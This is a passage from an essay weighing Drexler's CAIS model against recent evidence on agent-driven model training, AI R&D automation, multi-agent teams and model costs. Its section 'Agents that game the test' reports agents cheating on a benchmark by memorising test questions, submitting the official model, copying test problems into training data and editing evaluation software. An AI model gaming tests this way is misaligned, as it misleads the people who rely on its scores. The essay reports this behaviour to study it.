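| Graduate science questions | 8.5 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| **Weighted average** | **7.5** | **23.2** | **39.0** | **51.1** |

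Agents thus went from closing 36% of the gap between untrained and official models to closing 72% of it in about eight months. Some of that gap was easy to close because base models often give the right answer in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues found that showing base models a few worked examples, without any training, raised their average score to 18.1%. They expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, but expected further gains to be much harder.

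Human developers and the agent each had an advantage in this comparison. Expert teams used thousands of processor-hours on the official models, but they wanted models that were good at many things, while the agent had to raise only one score. The agent's task is the relevant one for Drexler's purposes, since a client with a single task doesn't need a model that is good at others. Agents have already beaten the official models on function calling, where a program can check the answer exactly, but they are still well behind on creative writing and competition mathematics.

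Agents have also tended to stick with one training method. In the experiments by Rank and colleagues, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and most kept adjusting it instead of trying another method. *TrainExplorer* addresses this with a library of more than 300 research papers. One agent uses the library to list possible strategies, a second proposes an experiment, a third builds and runs it, and a fourth works out why the score changed. Each experiment changes only one part of the pipeline, so its effect is easier to trace.

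This raised the share of experiments that switched strategy from 9.5% to 37.5%. With the same language model, GLM-5.2, Claude Code averaged 31.7%, more than seven points lower. The division of labour looks much like the one Drexler described, although here a single general-purpose model is used for every role.

### Agents that game the test

An agent that has to raise a model's score can sometimes do so without improving the model. Rank and colleagues banned training on the test questions and submitting a different model, and they used another language model as a judge to look for violations. A run that broke the rules got the untrained model's score. In one round of checks, the judge flagged contaminated training data 23 times across five agents.

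Some agents cheated crudely. One loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times so that its model would memorise them. Another repeatedly failed to train its model, then submitted the official version and noted this in its code. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data, in one case changing only the function names. In an earlier version of the experiment, an agent had edited the evaluation software to inflate its score.

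One agent may have broken a rule because it had forgotten it. After two and a half hours, the agent noted that it wasn't allowed to use OpenAI's models to generate training data. Several failed attempts later, with about three hours left, it used them anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text the agent could still see.

They also point out that Opus 4.6, the best performer, had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs, and suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for a general trend is weak because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags.

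Drexler separates development from use so that a fixed product can be tested, but this doesn't keep the test independent of the developer. If the agent building the quarry's detector can find the recordings that will be used to test it, a perfect score isn't evidence that the detector works. The tests need a separate owner who keeps the recordings where the builder can't reach them.

### How much of AI development is automated

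AI companies now use agents throughout their development work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best systems can complete AI research and development tasks that take experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. Building the quarry's detector might well fall within that range, but training a new flagship model doesn't.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's research and development from end to end, though some parts were becoming automated with people still involved. In a statement quoted in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Google said that its staff use AI in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas, though the amount varies by task.

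These findings fit together because speeding up one step only helps in proportion to the time that step took. If a step takes a fraction *p* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose writing code takes 40% of a project and AI makes that part ten times faster. The whole project then runs only about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding couldn't raise that above 1.7, because the tasks left to people would still take up most of the time.

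Several weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded more impressed. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Both accounts could be right, since AI help at many steps can produce better models without greatly shortening the whole cycle. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an assessment of the company's own development work.

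Change appears to be faster at Anthropic. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the leading companies have disclosed. By November, the model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Each company chooses its own measures, so the 26% doesn't show whether Anthropic is further along than Google.

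Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research divide development into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Agents do most of the work, which includes writing code, generating and filtering training data, and supplying the feedback that steers training. They also do most of the reviewing, which covers much of the testing and monitoring in Drexler's list. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

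Public code gives a less clear picture of review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined proposed code changes from 224 organisations and found traces of AI in 17% of them, a minimum because much AI use leaves no trace. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from accounts that automatically submit large numbers of them. AI-written changes from other accounts also got less review, but weighting the results by contributor removed that difference.

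People still make most of the decisions at the start and end of the process. They choose what to work on, and they decide whether to start an expensive training run or release a finished model. Pistillo and colleagues see signs that the choice of what to work on is beginning to shift away from people. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful part left to a person was setting the direction.

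It is harder to judge how well AI can interpret a client's request and define what would satisfy it. A language model can ask the quarry how many false alarms it will tolerate. But MLE-bench and PostTrainBench both give the agent a finished definition of success, so their scores don't measure whether an agent could have written a good one.

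## Does some part of the process have to be general itself?

Someone at the quarry's supplier had to read "warn us before a bearing goes" and work out that it called for sound recordings, a trained classifier and a limit on false alarms. The next client might want a contract translated or a bridge checked. This suggests an argument that any such process must contain a general system:

1. A comprehensive process accepts any request.
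2. For each request, some part of the process has to understand what the client wants, divide the work among services and judge the result.
3. A part that can do all this for any request is itself a general system.

The part that might have to be general is the coordinator. A defender of CAIS could propose replacing it with several narrower coordinators, one for medical requests, one for engineering and so on. But something would then have to decide which coordinator gets each request, and the same argument would apply to that dispatcher too. People can stop this regress by doing the coordinating themselves, but only until AI has automated their work as well.

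### What a coordinator needs to know

Premise 3 is less secure than it looks, because a system can accept any task without being able to perform every task. An operator at an old telephone exchange could connect any call without understanding the conversation. Drexler's directory of services finds the nearest match by arithmetic, so it too could route a question about cancer without any medical knowledge.

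Routing is the easiest part of the coordinator's job, though. Dividing up a request requires knowing how its parts depend on each other. For example, someone has to choose a microphone before anyone collects recordings, and the coordinator has to plan for that even if it can't do either task. It also has to judge the results. Some are easy to check, such as the factors of a number, but recognising sound legal advice takes nearly as much knowledge as giving it. The coordinator could send the advice to another service for criticism, but then it needs a way to tell which critic is reliable.

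A coordinator therefore needs to know a little about what almost every task involves, but it can be bad at doing most of them. In the terms José Hernández-Orallo's team used for test scores, it could be very general without being very capable. This weakens the regress objection but doesn't refute it, since a system with a modest understanding of every subject is still a general system.

### Ngo's case for unified systems

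Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, set out his objections in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He was sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. He doubted whether services could keep up with unified systems after that.

He argued that many complex tasks don't divide into separable parts. While writing his post, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and which kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how CAIS would divide up the work of understanding an idea, or how a service that understood it would work with another that wrote essays.

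Ngo accepts that an AGI might have modules, but he thinks it would be uncompetitive to require that people specify each module's role, or at least be able to understand it, because, like Shah, he expects systems that learn their own structure to do better. He also thinks CAIS needs this requirement. Without it, any useful piece of computation would count as a service, including each lobe of a human brain, and calling the lobes services would not make the brain safer.

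Even when a task divides, the parts may call for the same abilities. A person uses much the same memory and reasoning to plan a holiday as to check an invoice. If many services need the same abilities, Ngo expects it to be more efficient to merge them. The merged system would be better still if it could learn new tasks as fast as people do, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. By then, he says, it would be the sort of AGI that people usually worry about rather than a service. He concludes that metalearning doesn't fit naturally into CAIS.

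Ngo's remaining objection concerns the coordinator, which he calls an overseer. Combining bounded modules to perform arbitrary new tasks takes a broad understanding of the world and may also take a different kind of training. Developers often train a system in episodes that each end with a score and a fresh start, so the training doesn't reward planning beyond the end of an episode. An overseer that had to carry out and monitor complex plans would probably need arbitrarily long episodes, and Ngo doubts it would stay as bounded as the services it directs.

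He sums this up as a dilemma. Powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. There might be a middle range of services that are weak enough to test and strong enough to combine. Its width depends on how much performance a process loses when it divides its work.

### Replies from Drexler and Shah

Drexler writes that the general capacity to develop services is "not itself a thing or an agent, but a pool of functionality". The pool would include services that predict what people will approve of, propose products, design them and look for security flaws. Some of these have to be separate because they have opposing jobs, such as designing a plan and criticizing it. This account clearly explains how a whole could be general without a general part, but it leaves open what would coordinate the services.

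Drexler argues that coordination is another specialised job. Developing and running a chemical plant involves organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations, but in his view the knowledge needed to manage across these fields has only limited overlap with the knowledge needed within them. That is plausible for a plant manager, who deals with the same few departments every day, but a coordinator that accepts any request would face a new set of fields each time.

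Drexler also gives an example of a coordinator inside a neural network. In a translation system from 2017, a managerial component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few "experts", small networks that it chose from a pool of thousands. The managerial component only had to choose suitable experts, which then processed the fragment. The experts all started with the same design and specialised during training. No engineer decided what each would specialise in, and their specialities were peculiar mixtures of grammar and meaning. Ngo predicted that learned structure of this kind would win, so the example supports Ngo about as much as it supports Drexler.

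Drexler has a better reply on shared faculties. Many services can use the same lower-level service, and training it for one use improves it for similar uses elsewhere. The holiday planner and the invoice checker could share a language service without merging into one system. A commenter on Shah's summary, jvmncs, suggested training connected services jointly, so that errors in a translation service would also be used to correct the language service it relied on. Shah broadly agreed, but thought the signals between the services would become harder for people to interpret. Joint training could therefore provide some of the benefits of integration while reducing the transparency that Drexler valued in keeping services separate.

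In an email that Shah published with permission, Drexler rejected the intuition that an AGI agent would inherently be more flexible or efficient than comparable services. He attributed this intuition to the same illusion of simplicity that he thinks makes the picture of AGI as an agent appealing. The task has structure whether an agent or a set of services performs it, but a system that learns the structure might find a better one than its designers would.

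### A tree of questions

Shah compared CAIS to iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI on questions too hard for a person to answer or check directly. A person with AI assistants breaks a question into smaller ones, and the assistants keep dividing those until each is simple enough to answer. Together they combine the answers, step by step, into an answer to the original question. Developers then train a new system to give that final answer directly, and it becomes the assistant for still harder questions.

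Shah reads CAIS as predicting that something similar will happen across all of machine learning without anyone planning it. At any time, the process would look like a tree only one or two levels deep, with existing services at the bottom and a task that combines them at the top. Once a combination became a service itself, people could build the next tree on top of it.

This helps with the regress because no part has to plan the whole job. A coordinator makes one split and leaves the rest to the parts below. Ngo thought his point about indivisible tasks probably counted against amplification too, but less strongly, because amplification can have many layers of division that no person understands. The comparison also doesn't show that the coordinator can be narrow. Even if each split is small, the top coordinator still has to make sense of any question it receives.

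Wei Dai accepted the picture of a tree but worried that services crucial for safety might appear only fairly high in it, or outside it altogether, while access to the services lower down would be hard to limit. His example was a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. There is little data to train it on, and a narrow system could easily miss consequences that had no precedent. A general reasoner might do better, but he expected AI to have already created many risky technologies by the time one existed. Shah replied that this seemed right. If so, a safe process needs broad understanding early, in some of its judges as well as in its coordinator.

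### Experiments with teams

In the discussion of Ngo's post, he and Shah agreed that their dispute depended on how well tasks can be divided. Researchers can now test this by giving the same tasks to one language-model agent and to a team of agents.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using models such as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some teams had a coordinator that assigned work and combined the results. In others, the agents debated as equals, worked separately, or had a coordinator and some contact with each other. Single agents and teams had the same limit on total reasoning rounds. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate.

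| Task | One agent's success rate | Team with a coordinator | Best result reported for a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3% | −2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −39% |

The average change across all tasks and team designs was −0.3%, but the effect depended heavily on the task. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, the steps for crafting an object have to be done in order. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a diorite wall, move the material into place and craft the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another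 to check an inventory that everyone could already see, which left one agent doing the only necessary work.

The crafting result supports Ngo's claim that some tasks don't divide well, but the difficulty he had with his essay was somewhat different. The wall was so simple that there was hardly anything to divide, and a sensible coordinator would have given the whole job to one agent. The software result is closer to his case because those agents were fixing real faults in large programs. The losses there were small for every design except the one with isolated workers.

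Teams didn't need a coordinator either. Averaged over all the tasks, teams of equals succeeded 47.7% of the time, teams with a coordinator 46.3% and single agents 46.6%. Isolated workers succeeded only 37.0% of the time, because their answers weren't compared before being combined. Agents can evidently share coordination, though every agent in these teams was a general-purpose model.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The office tasks are an exception, since one agent did well and a team of equals still did better. The evidence for the threshold also weakens once the analysis accounts for having only six sets of tasks.

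### The cost of passing work on

A team of agents can look better than it is because it makes more attempts. In *PACE*, an audit of nine studies (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than single-agent methods that also had several tries or a similar budget. Teams did worse on average in eight of the studies and better in one. In one of the experiments, by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%, so the debate seemed to help. But a majority vote on the five agents' answers before they debated would have been right 74.7% of the time.

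When every agent reads the same material, dividing a task among them can lose information, because a message can't contain more information about the answer than the material its sender had, and it may contain less. Tran and Kiela make this argument in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), using a mathematical result called the data processing inequality. In their experiments on questions that take several steps of reasoning, single agents matched or beat teams that had the same number of thinking tokens (the fragments of text a model generates while reasoning).

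Teams have a clearer advantage when their members know different things. Suppose each of three agents holds a random 0 or 1, and the question is whether the sum of the three numbers is odd. All three together can answer with certainty, but any two can only guess. A development process often has to divide information this way, as when the quarry's supplier keeps the test recordings from whoever builds the detector.

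The argument from lost information also assumes that an agent makes full use of everything it has read. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, drop that assumption, because models become less reliable as the text they have to keep track of grows. Their model gives each step a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the step's chance of success. Losses add up, so

chance of completing the task = e^(−total loss)

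Their running example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. With their illustrative numbers, the agent's loss at step *t* is 0.007 + 0.002*t*, so its chance of a mistake grows from about 1% at the first step to 19% at the hundredth. A fresh agent at each step would have a loss of only 0.0105, but each handoff adds 0.02, because the summary that one agent leaves for the next may omit something. The first agent needs no summary, so its loss is 0.009. The totals for *L* steps are:

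- one agent throughout: 0.008*L* + 0.001*L*²
- a fresh agent at every step: 0.0305*L* − 0.0215

The single agent does better on ledgers of up to 21 steps, and fresh agents do better on longer ones. For a 10-step ledger, the single agent has an 84% chance of success and fresh agents have a 75% chance. For 100 steps, the chances are 0.002% and 5%. Changing agents every five steps raises the chance for 100 steps to 16%, so it works better there than using a fresh agent for every step.

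Anchan and Sen then measured both kinds of loss on a real ledger task and used the measurements to predict that a team would start to outperform a single agent at 10 steps. They tested 20, 50 and 100 steps, and the team did better each time. They didn't test shorter ledgers, where the single agent should have done better, and they used only one model and one task. Still, the result explains how researchers could reach opposite conclusions about teams and neither be wrong.

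Larger teams spend more of their effort on coordination. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a single agent took about 7 turns per task, and extrapolating a curve fitted to much smaller teams gives 157 turns for a team of ten. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents building applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. The best way to organize the work can also depend on the model. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents wrote programs and proved them correct. Gemini 3 did much better when it divided the work into subgoals, but GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models did better working through it in sequence.

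### Who works out how to divide the task?

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme division so far. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs take 1,048,575 moves, so an agent that gets 99% of its moves right has practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

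The team gave each move to separate agents and had them vote until one answer was *k* votes ahead. If a single agent is right with probability *p*, and there is only one likely wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If *p* is 99% and the votes are independent, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves correctly, and a lead of four gives 99%. The real system also discarded badly formatted answers, which can be a sign of faulty reasoning. It used fairly small models and completed the puzzle without an error.

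The coordinator here was an ordinary program that passed on the position of the discs and counted votes, so coordination doesn't always require a general system. But Meyerson and colleagues had defined the steps in advance, and they describe automatically finding the best way to divide a task into steps as an open question. A process that accepts any request has to do this for each new task.

Anchan and Sen report a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues which suggests that knowing how to divide a task is the difficult part. Six automated frameworks for building teams nearly always lost to a single model that voted over several of its own answers, which often cost less than a tenth as much. But on one task with a great deal to keep track of, a division designed by a human expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while the automated frameworks failed.

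Research on why teams fail suggests the same conclusion. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a study in which Cemri and colleagues examined more than 1,600 records of teams working in seven frameworks. They found 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of results. These correspond fairly closely to the coordinator's jobs of dividing, assigning and judging. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models wouldn't be enough to fix every failure, because a badly organised group can fail even if its members are capable. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises an earlier stage of the research, which found that clearer roles and better orchestration weren't enough either.

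Some of a coordinator's decisions may still be simple. Kim and colleagues fitted a 20-parameter formula that picked the best of their five designs, including the single agent, for 87% of held-back cases, compared with 20% for random choice. The formula uses facts such as the number of tools available and how often a single agent succeeds, and no knowledge of finance or Minecraft. But the held-back cases came from the same six sets of tasks as the cases used to fit the formula, and someone had to run the single agent first to learn its success rate. The formula was much worse at predicting success on a set of tasks that weren't used to fit it, which is the situation a comprehensive process would face with an unusual request.

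### If the coordinator is a general-purpose model

In current systems, the coordinator is usually a general-purpose model. That was true of the teams that Kim and colleagues tested, and *TrainExplorer* used a single language model for all four of its roles. So these experiments mostly compare one generalist with several. They show the overhead of passing work between agents, which specialised services would also have, but not how much a team could gain if each member were better at its own part than any generalist, which is the advantage Drexler was counting on.

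The coordinator doesn't have to be the strongest model in the team. On the web-research task, Kim and colleagues found that a weak coordinator with strong workers did better than a strong coordinator with weak workers, for models from all three companies. With Anthropic's models, the weak coordinator and strong workers also beat a team of only strong models, by 42% to 32%. OpenAI's and Google's models showed no such benefit, so this result may not generalise. The weak coordinators were still general-purpose models, so the experiment supports the idea that a coordinator can be general without being very capable, but it doesn't show whether a narrow one would work.

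Suppose a development process has a general-purpose model as its coordinator. The process can still be generally intelligent, and the quarry still gets a detector that can only listen to bearings. But the stronger engineering claim, that nothing inside the process has to be general, would not accurately describe that process. The weaker claim, that nothing inside it has to be a general *agent*, would still hold as long as the model had no open-ended goals of its own. Ngo's point about long episodes is a reason to doubt that the model would remain without such goals, which matters for safety.

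Using a general model doesn't prove that one is necessary. Developers may choose it because it already exists and costs less than designing a set of narrow coordinators. A simple router could, in principle, send each request to a specialist coordinator for acoustics, medicine or law. The stronger claim would then hold for requests that fit within one field. The quarry's request spans several, because it involves sound, machinery, the cost of a stopped conveyor and the patience of a repair crew. Nobody has yet shown that narrow coordinators can handle an open-ended stream of such requests, whereas a general-purpose model can at least start on any of them. A firm that already runs such a model could also let it answer some requests itself, without building a new system.

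## Have general-purpose models made the claim obsolete?

Companies now sell general models directly to the public. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week. Someone who needs a contract translated can paste it into one of these systems and read the translation a minute later, without anyone first developing a translation system.

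The commercial success of general products doesn't refute the view that generality belongs to the development process, though it looks awkward for it. Drexler claimed only that no deployed system *has* to be general, so refuting the claim would require finding work that only a general product could do. The claim could also be true and hardly matter, if narrow products could do all the work but were rarely worth building.

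### One network, many services

In his 2019 Future of Humanity Institute report, Drexler took it as obvious that AI systems were specialised, and called generality "a challenge, not a default". He thought it would be surprising if a single network design proved best for playing Go, identifying faces and translating into French. He expected diminishing returns from extending one system to all of human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what doing so could mean. So he asked how developers could combine narrow networks into something that looked broad and seamless from outside.

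Within a few years, companies were doing nearly the reverse. A translation app and a coding assistant may now be the same network sold under two names.

Drexler's expectation held up better outside language. In his June 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he notes that the strongest language models had hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The strongest speech recognisers had at most about 2 billion, and the strongest robot controllers about 0.1 billion. These are rough figures from a footnote, and a small model isn't necessarily narrow. Still, a controller thousands of times smaller than a language model is unlikely to be able to also do the language model's job.

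Shah argued against Drexler that systems trained end to end (all at once on the final result) tend to beat hand-designed structures. Evidence from computer vision and language processing already supported this in 2019, and he thought robotics was going the same way.

Shah's point explains why nobody now builds a translator out of hand-designed parts, but not why the same network should also write code. End-to-end training alone doesn't produce that range, since a face recogniser trained this way still only recognises faces.

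### Barnett's missing piece

In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler's 2019 report had neglected foundation models, large models that developers train once on very varied data and then adapt to many uses. His impression from the report was that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy, though he allowed that Drexler might not have intended this. On that reading, automation would spread from task to task, starting with those that were cheapest to automate.

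Training a separate model for each task made sense when training was cheap, but it is extremely wasteful when good performance takes an enormous training run. Barnett gives an example with invented prices. Suppose automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, but a developer can instead spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. The first task costs $1 trillion either way. Ten tasks cost $10 trillion if each is automated from scratch and $1.009 trillion if they share the general model.

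Barnett concluded that automation could happen all at once, since whoever can afford to automate the first task can soon afford to automate almost all of them, though he noted that models had become more general gradually from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He also concluded that only a few firms could supply the underlying models. He thought that a firm training with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would end up with practically no customers.

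He still expected products to specialise, because general models cost more to run. Once a firm has adapted a model to a task, it will want to compress the model as far as the task allows. A translation model could become quite small, whereas a system doing a chief executive's job might need as much breadth as possible.

Barnett's example damages Drexler's claim less than it first appears to. The $999 billion pays for a general model that no client has to receive, and each client gets a $1 billion adaptation of it, so most of the generality stays on the development side. But that side now centres on one very broad and very expensive component instead of the pool of loosely connected tools that Drexler described.

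A commenter on the post thought Barnett was being too generous to Drexler. The commenter wrote that AI could have developed into Drexler's world of tools that people combine like products in an economy, but "instead we have three big labs with three big foundation models". The commenter counted the millions of running copies of GPT-4 as one AI because they were identical. Barnett agreed that this was evidence against Drexler's view, but answered that GPT-4 was still a bounded service and that a broadly capable worker can have a specialised job, as human assistants do.

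The claim about deployed systems depends less on how many AIs there are than on what each one can do, and every copy of a general model is as general as the original. The commenter did say that millions of differently adapted versions of the biggest models, belonging to different companies, would look more like Drexler's forecast. In 2023 the commenter could see this happening only with smaller models.

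### How Drexler changed his mind

In a reassessment published in 2023, Drexler wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and that language models had turned out very differently from anything he anticipated. A single technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

He still thought his abstract model fitted reality quite well, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and through prompts that set the context. He summed this up as "Generality facilitates specialization." One of his examples was distillation, in which developers use a large model to help train a small one. In the work he cited, much smaller models built for a single task had outperformed large language models. This is close to what he described in 2019, when he wrote of a development process that has broad capabilities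 but produces narrow systems.

Drexler conceded more about his argument that an AGI agent only looks simple. Language models show that training can give one network very broad abilities without anyone designing the parts. He said this undercuts his argument "significantly (but not decisively)", and that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought.

The concession applies to the stronger engineering claim that no part of the process has to be general. A developer who starts every product from the same very broad model isn't relying only on narrow parts.

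By 2025, Drexler saw a permanent role for general-purpose models. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he argues that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". He expects large models to interpret requests, keep track of context and pass work to smaller models with deeper knowledge of a field, much as a prime contractor relies on suppliers. In a footnote, he admits he'd had no idea how strong and general language models could become, but he maintains that his broader picture still holds.

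The later *Framework for a Hypercapable World* goes a little further, describing models "proliferating into thousands of distinct roles and configurations". Some of the variety that was in separately trained networks in 2019 is now in the roles that a single network can play.

The essay also asserts that compound systems, which have several components, have become dominant. It supports this with a weaker claim, a 2024 statement from Berkeley AI Research that such systems were *increasingly* producing the best results. A compound system also doesn't have to contain any specialists. TrainExplorer, for example, has none.

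Drexler has therefore kept the idea that general intelligence lies in a system of services and in the process that extends it, but he no longer expects the components to be mostly narrow. This is a real concession, though his original definition never depended on that expectation.

### When development takes one sentence

Suppose a law office gives a general-purpose model the instruction "List every clause that lets the supplier raise its price" and saves it to use on each incoming contract. The office now has a narrow service, made in seconds, that it could sell to other firms under a separate name. If this counts as development, then development now amounts to writing a sentence. The general system is also deployed, because it runs every time someone checks a contract.

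This can reasonably be called the fastest version of what Drexler described. The model provided a new service within seconds of a request, without any change to its parameters, whereas a client might wait 35 years for Levin's search.

A general-purpose model also removes a trade-off in Drexler's picture of task space, where services that covered a broad range of tasks were slow. It covers an enormous range of tasks and answers at once.

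Drexler's argument begins from the difference between acquiring an ability and exercising it. The model could already read contracts before the law office wrote its sentence, because the company that trained it had developed that ability months earlier. On this view, the general model is the product, and the office is using it rather than developing anything.

A prompt can bring out a good deal of a model's ability without any learning in the usual sense. For example, Rank and colleagues raised base models' scores just by showing them a few worked examples.

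Some prompts do more than that. The quarry might paste in the manual for a machine launched after the model was trained, along with twenty labelled faults. The model may then be able to diagnose faults it couldn't have diagnosed otherwise. This is closer to developing a capability, although the capability lasts only while the material is in the input.

The cases can be told apart by whether the product would still work without the developer's general system. The bearing detector would, even if its supplier went bankrupt. The contract checker would stop working, because it is only a one-sentence instruction to the general model.

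| How a developer makes a contract checker | Rough time | What runs when a client uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Writes an instruction | Seconds or minutes | The general model |
| Fine-tunes a general model | Hours or days | An adapted copy of the general model |
| Trains a small model, perhaps on a large model's answers | Hours to weeks | The small model |

A small model trained to handle contracts is plainly the kind of product Drexler had in mind. A fine-tuned copy of a general model is harder to classify, because it is an open question how narrow the copy is. A general model that has only been instructed to handle contracts is still general when deployed, even if an office puts it behind a website that accepts only contracts.

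Prompting therefore disproves the claim that no deployed system is general, but not the claim that none has to be, since someone could still have built the small model instead.

A personal assistant is a more promising counterexample, because its owner pays for something that can handle whatever comes up next. Drexler's 2019 answer would be a coordinator that draws on a directory of narrow services. It is doubtful that the coordinator could itself be narrow. Even if it could, the owner would have to wait whenever no existing service covered a request, while someone using a rival assistant built on a general model would not. So an assistant of Drexler's kind might not find buyers even if it worked.

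### When is a specialised system worth building?

Breadth used to cost time, and now it mainly costs money on each use. Suppose a general model costs 5 cents per use and a specialised system costs 0.5 cents. If the specialised system costs *B* dollars to build, it has paid for itself after this many uses:

B ÷ (0.05 − 0.005)

The answer is about 44,400 uses for a building cost of $2,000, which was each quarry's share of the detector in the earlier example, and about 440 for a building cost of $20.

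Twenty dollars is a plausible price for training a specialist model. If a processor rents for $2 an hour, an agent trained Gemma to write Python for about $23, including the cost of the agent's own language model. However, the trained model still failed most of its test problems.

How often the client needs the task done decides most cases. A detector that checks a bearing once a minute reaches 44,400 uses in 31 days. A year of those checks would cost about $26,000 with the general model, assuming it could do the job, and about $2,600 with the detector. A person with one contract to translate pays 5 cents to use the general model. Building even a $20 translator wouldn't make sense for them, because a one-off task never repays the cost of building a system for it.

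### Prices that keep falling

These calculations assume constant prices, but prices have been falling. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, tracked the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. At that rate, a general model that costs 5 cents per use today will cost less than 0.4 cents in a year, which is cheaper than the specialised system at 0.5 cents.

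The specialised system therefore has a deadline of about 11 months, when the general model's price reaches 0.5 cents. Only uses before then save any money. If the price falls at a steady percentage rate over that period, it averages 1.95 cents:

(5 − 0.5) ÷ ln(5/0.5) = 1.95

So if the client uses the system at an even pace, each use saves 1.45 cents on average rather than 4.5. The $2,000 system now needs about 137,500 uses by the deadline to pay for itself, roughly three times as many as before. That number doesn't depend on how quickly the price falls, but a faster fall leaves less time to reach it.

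Estimates of how fast costs are falling vary a good deal. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of getting a correct answer from a model fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.23-fold a year on the harder AIME 2024.

| Yearly fall in the general model's price | Time until it matches the specialised system | Uses per day needed to repay $2,000 | Uses per day needed to repay $20 |
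|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | 24 months | 192 | 2 |
| 13-fold | 11 months | 420 | 4 |
| 24.5-fold | 9 months | 523 | 5 |

The quarry's detector is used 1,440 times a day, which easily exceeds all of these thresholds. At the 13-fold rate, it pays for itself in 35 days instead of 31. A law office that checks ten contracts a day should build a checker if a good one really costs only $20, but not if it costs $2,000.

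An average can also be a poor guide to a particular task. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of scoring 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. This cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop that is far faster than 13-fold a year. Nobody knows which rate would apply to listening for bad bearings, which isn't much like a science exam or a game of chess.

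The price of a given score falls only for clients who keep moving to newer models, and a careful client has to retest a saved instruction after each move, which makes prompting less attractive than the table suggests. But the client in the table gets full value from a specialised system only if it stays good enough to keep, and that client may want changes that would take seconds with a prompt but would require a new round of training with a specialised system.

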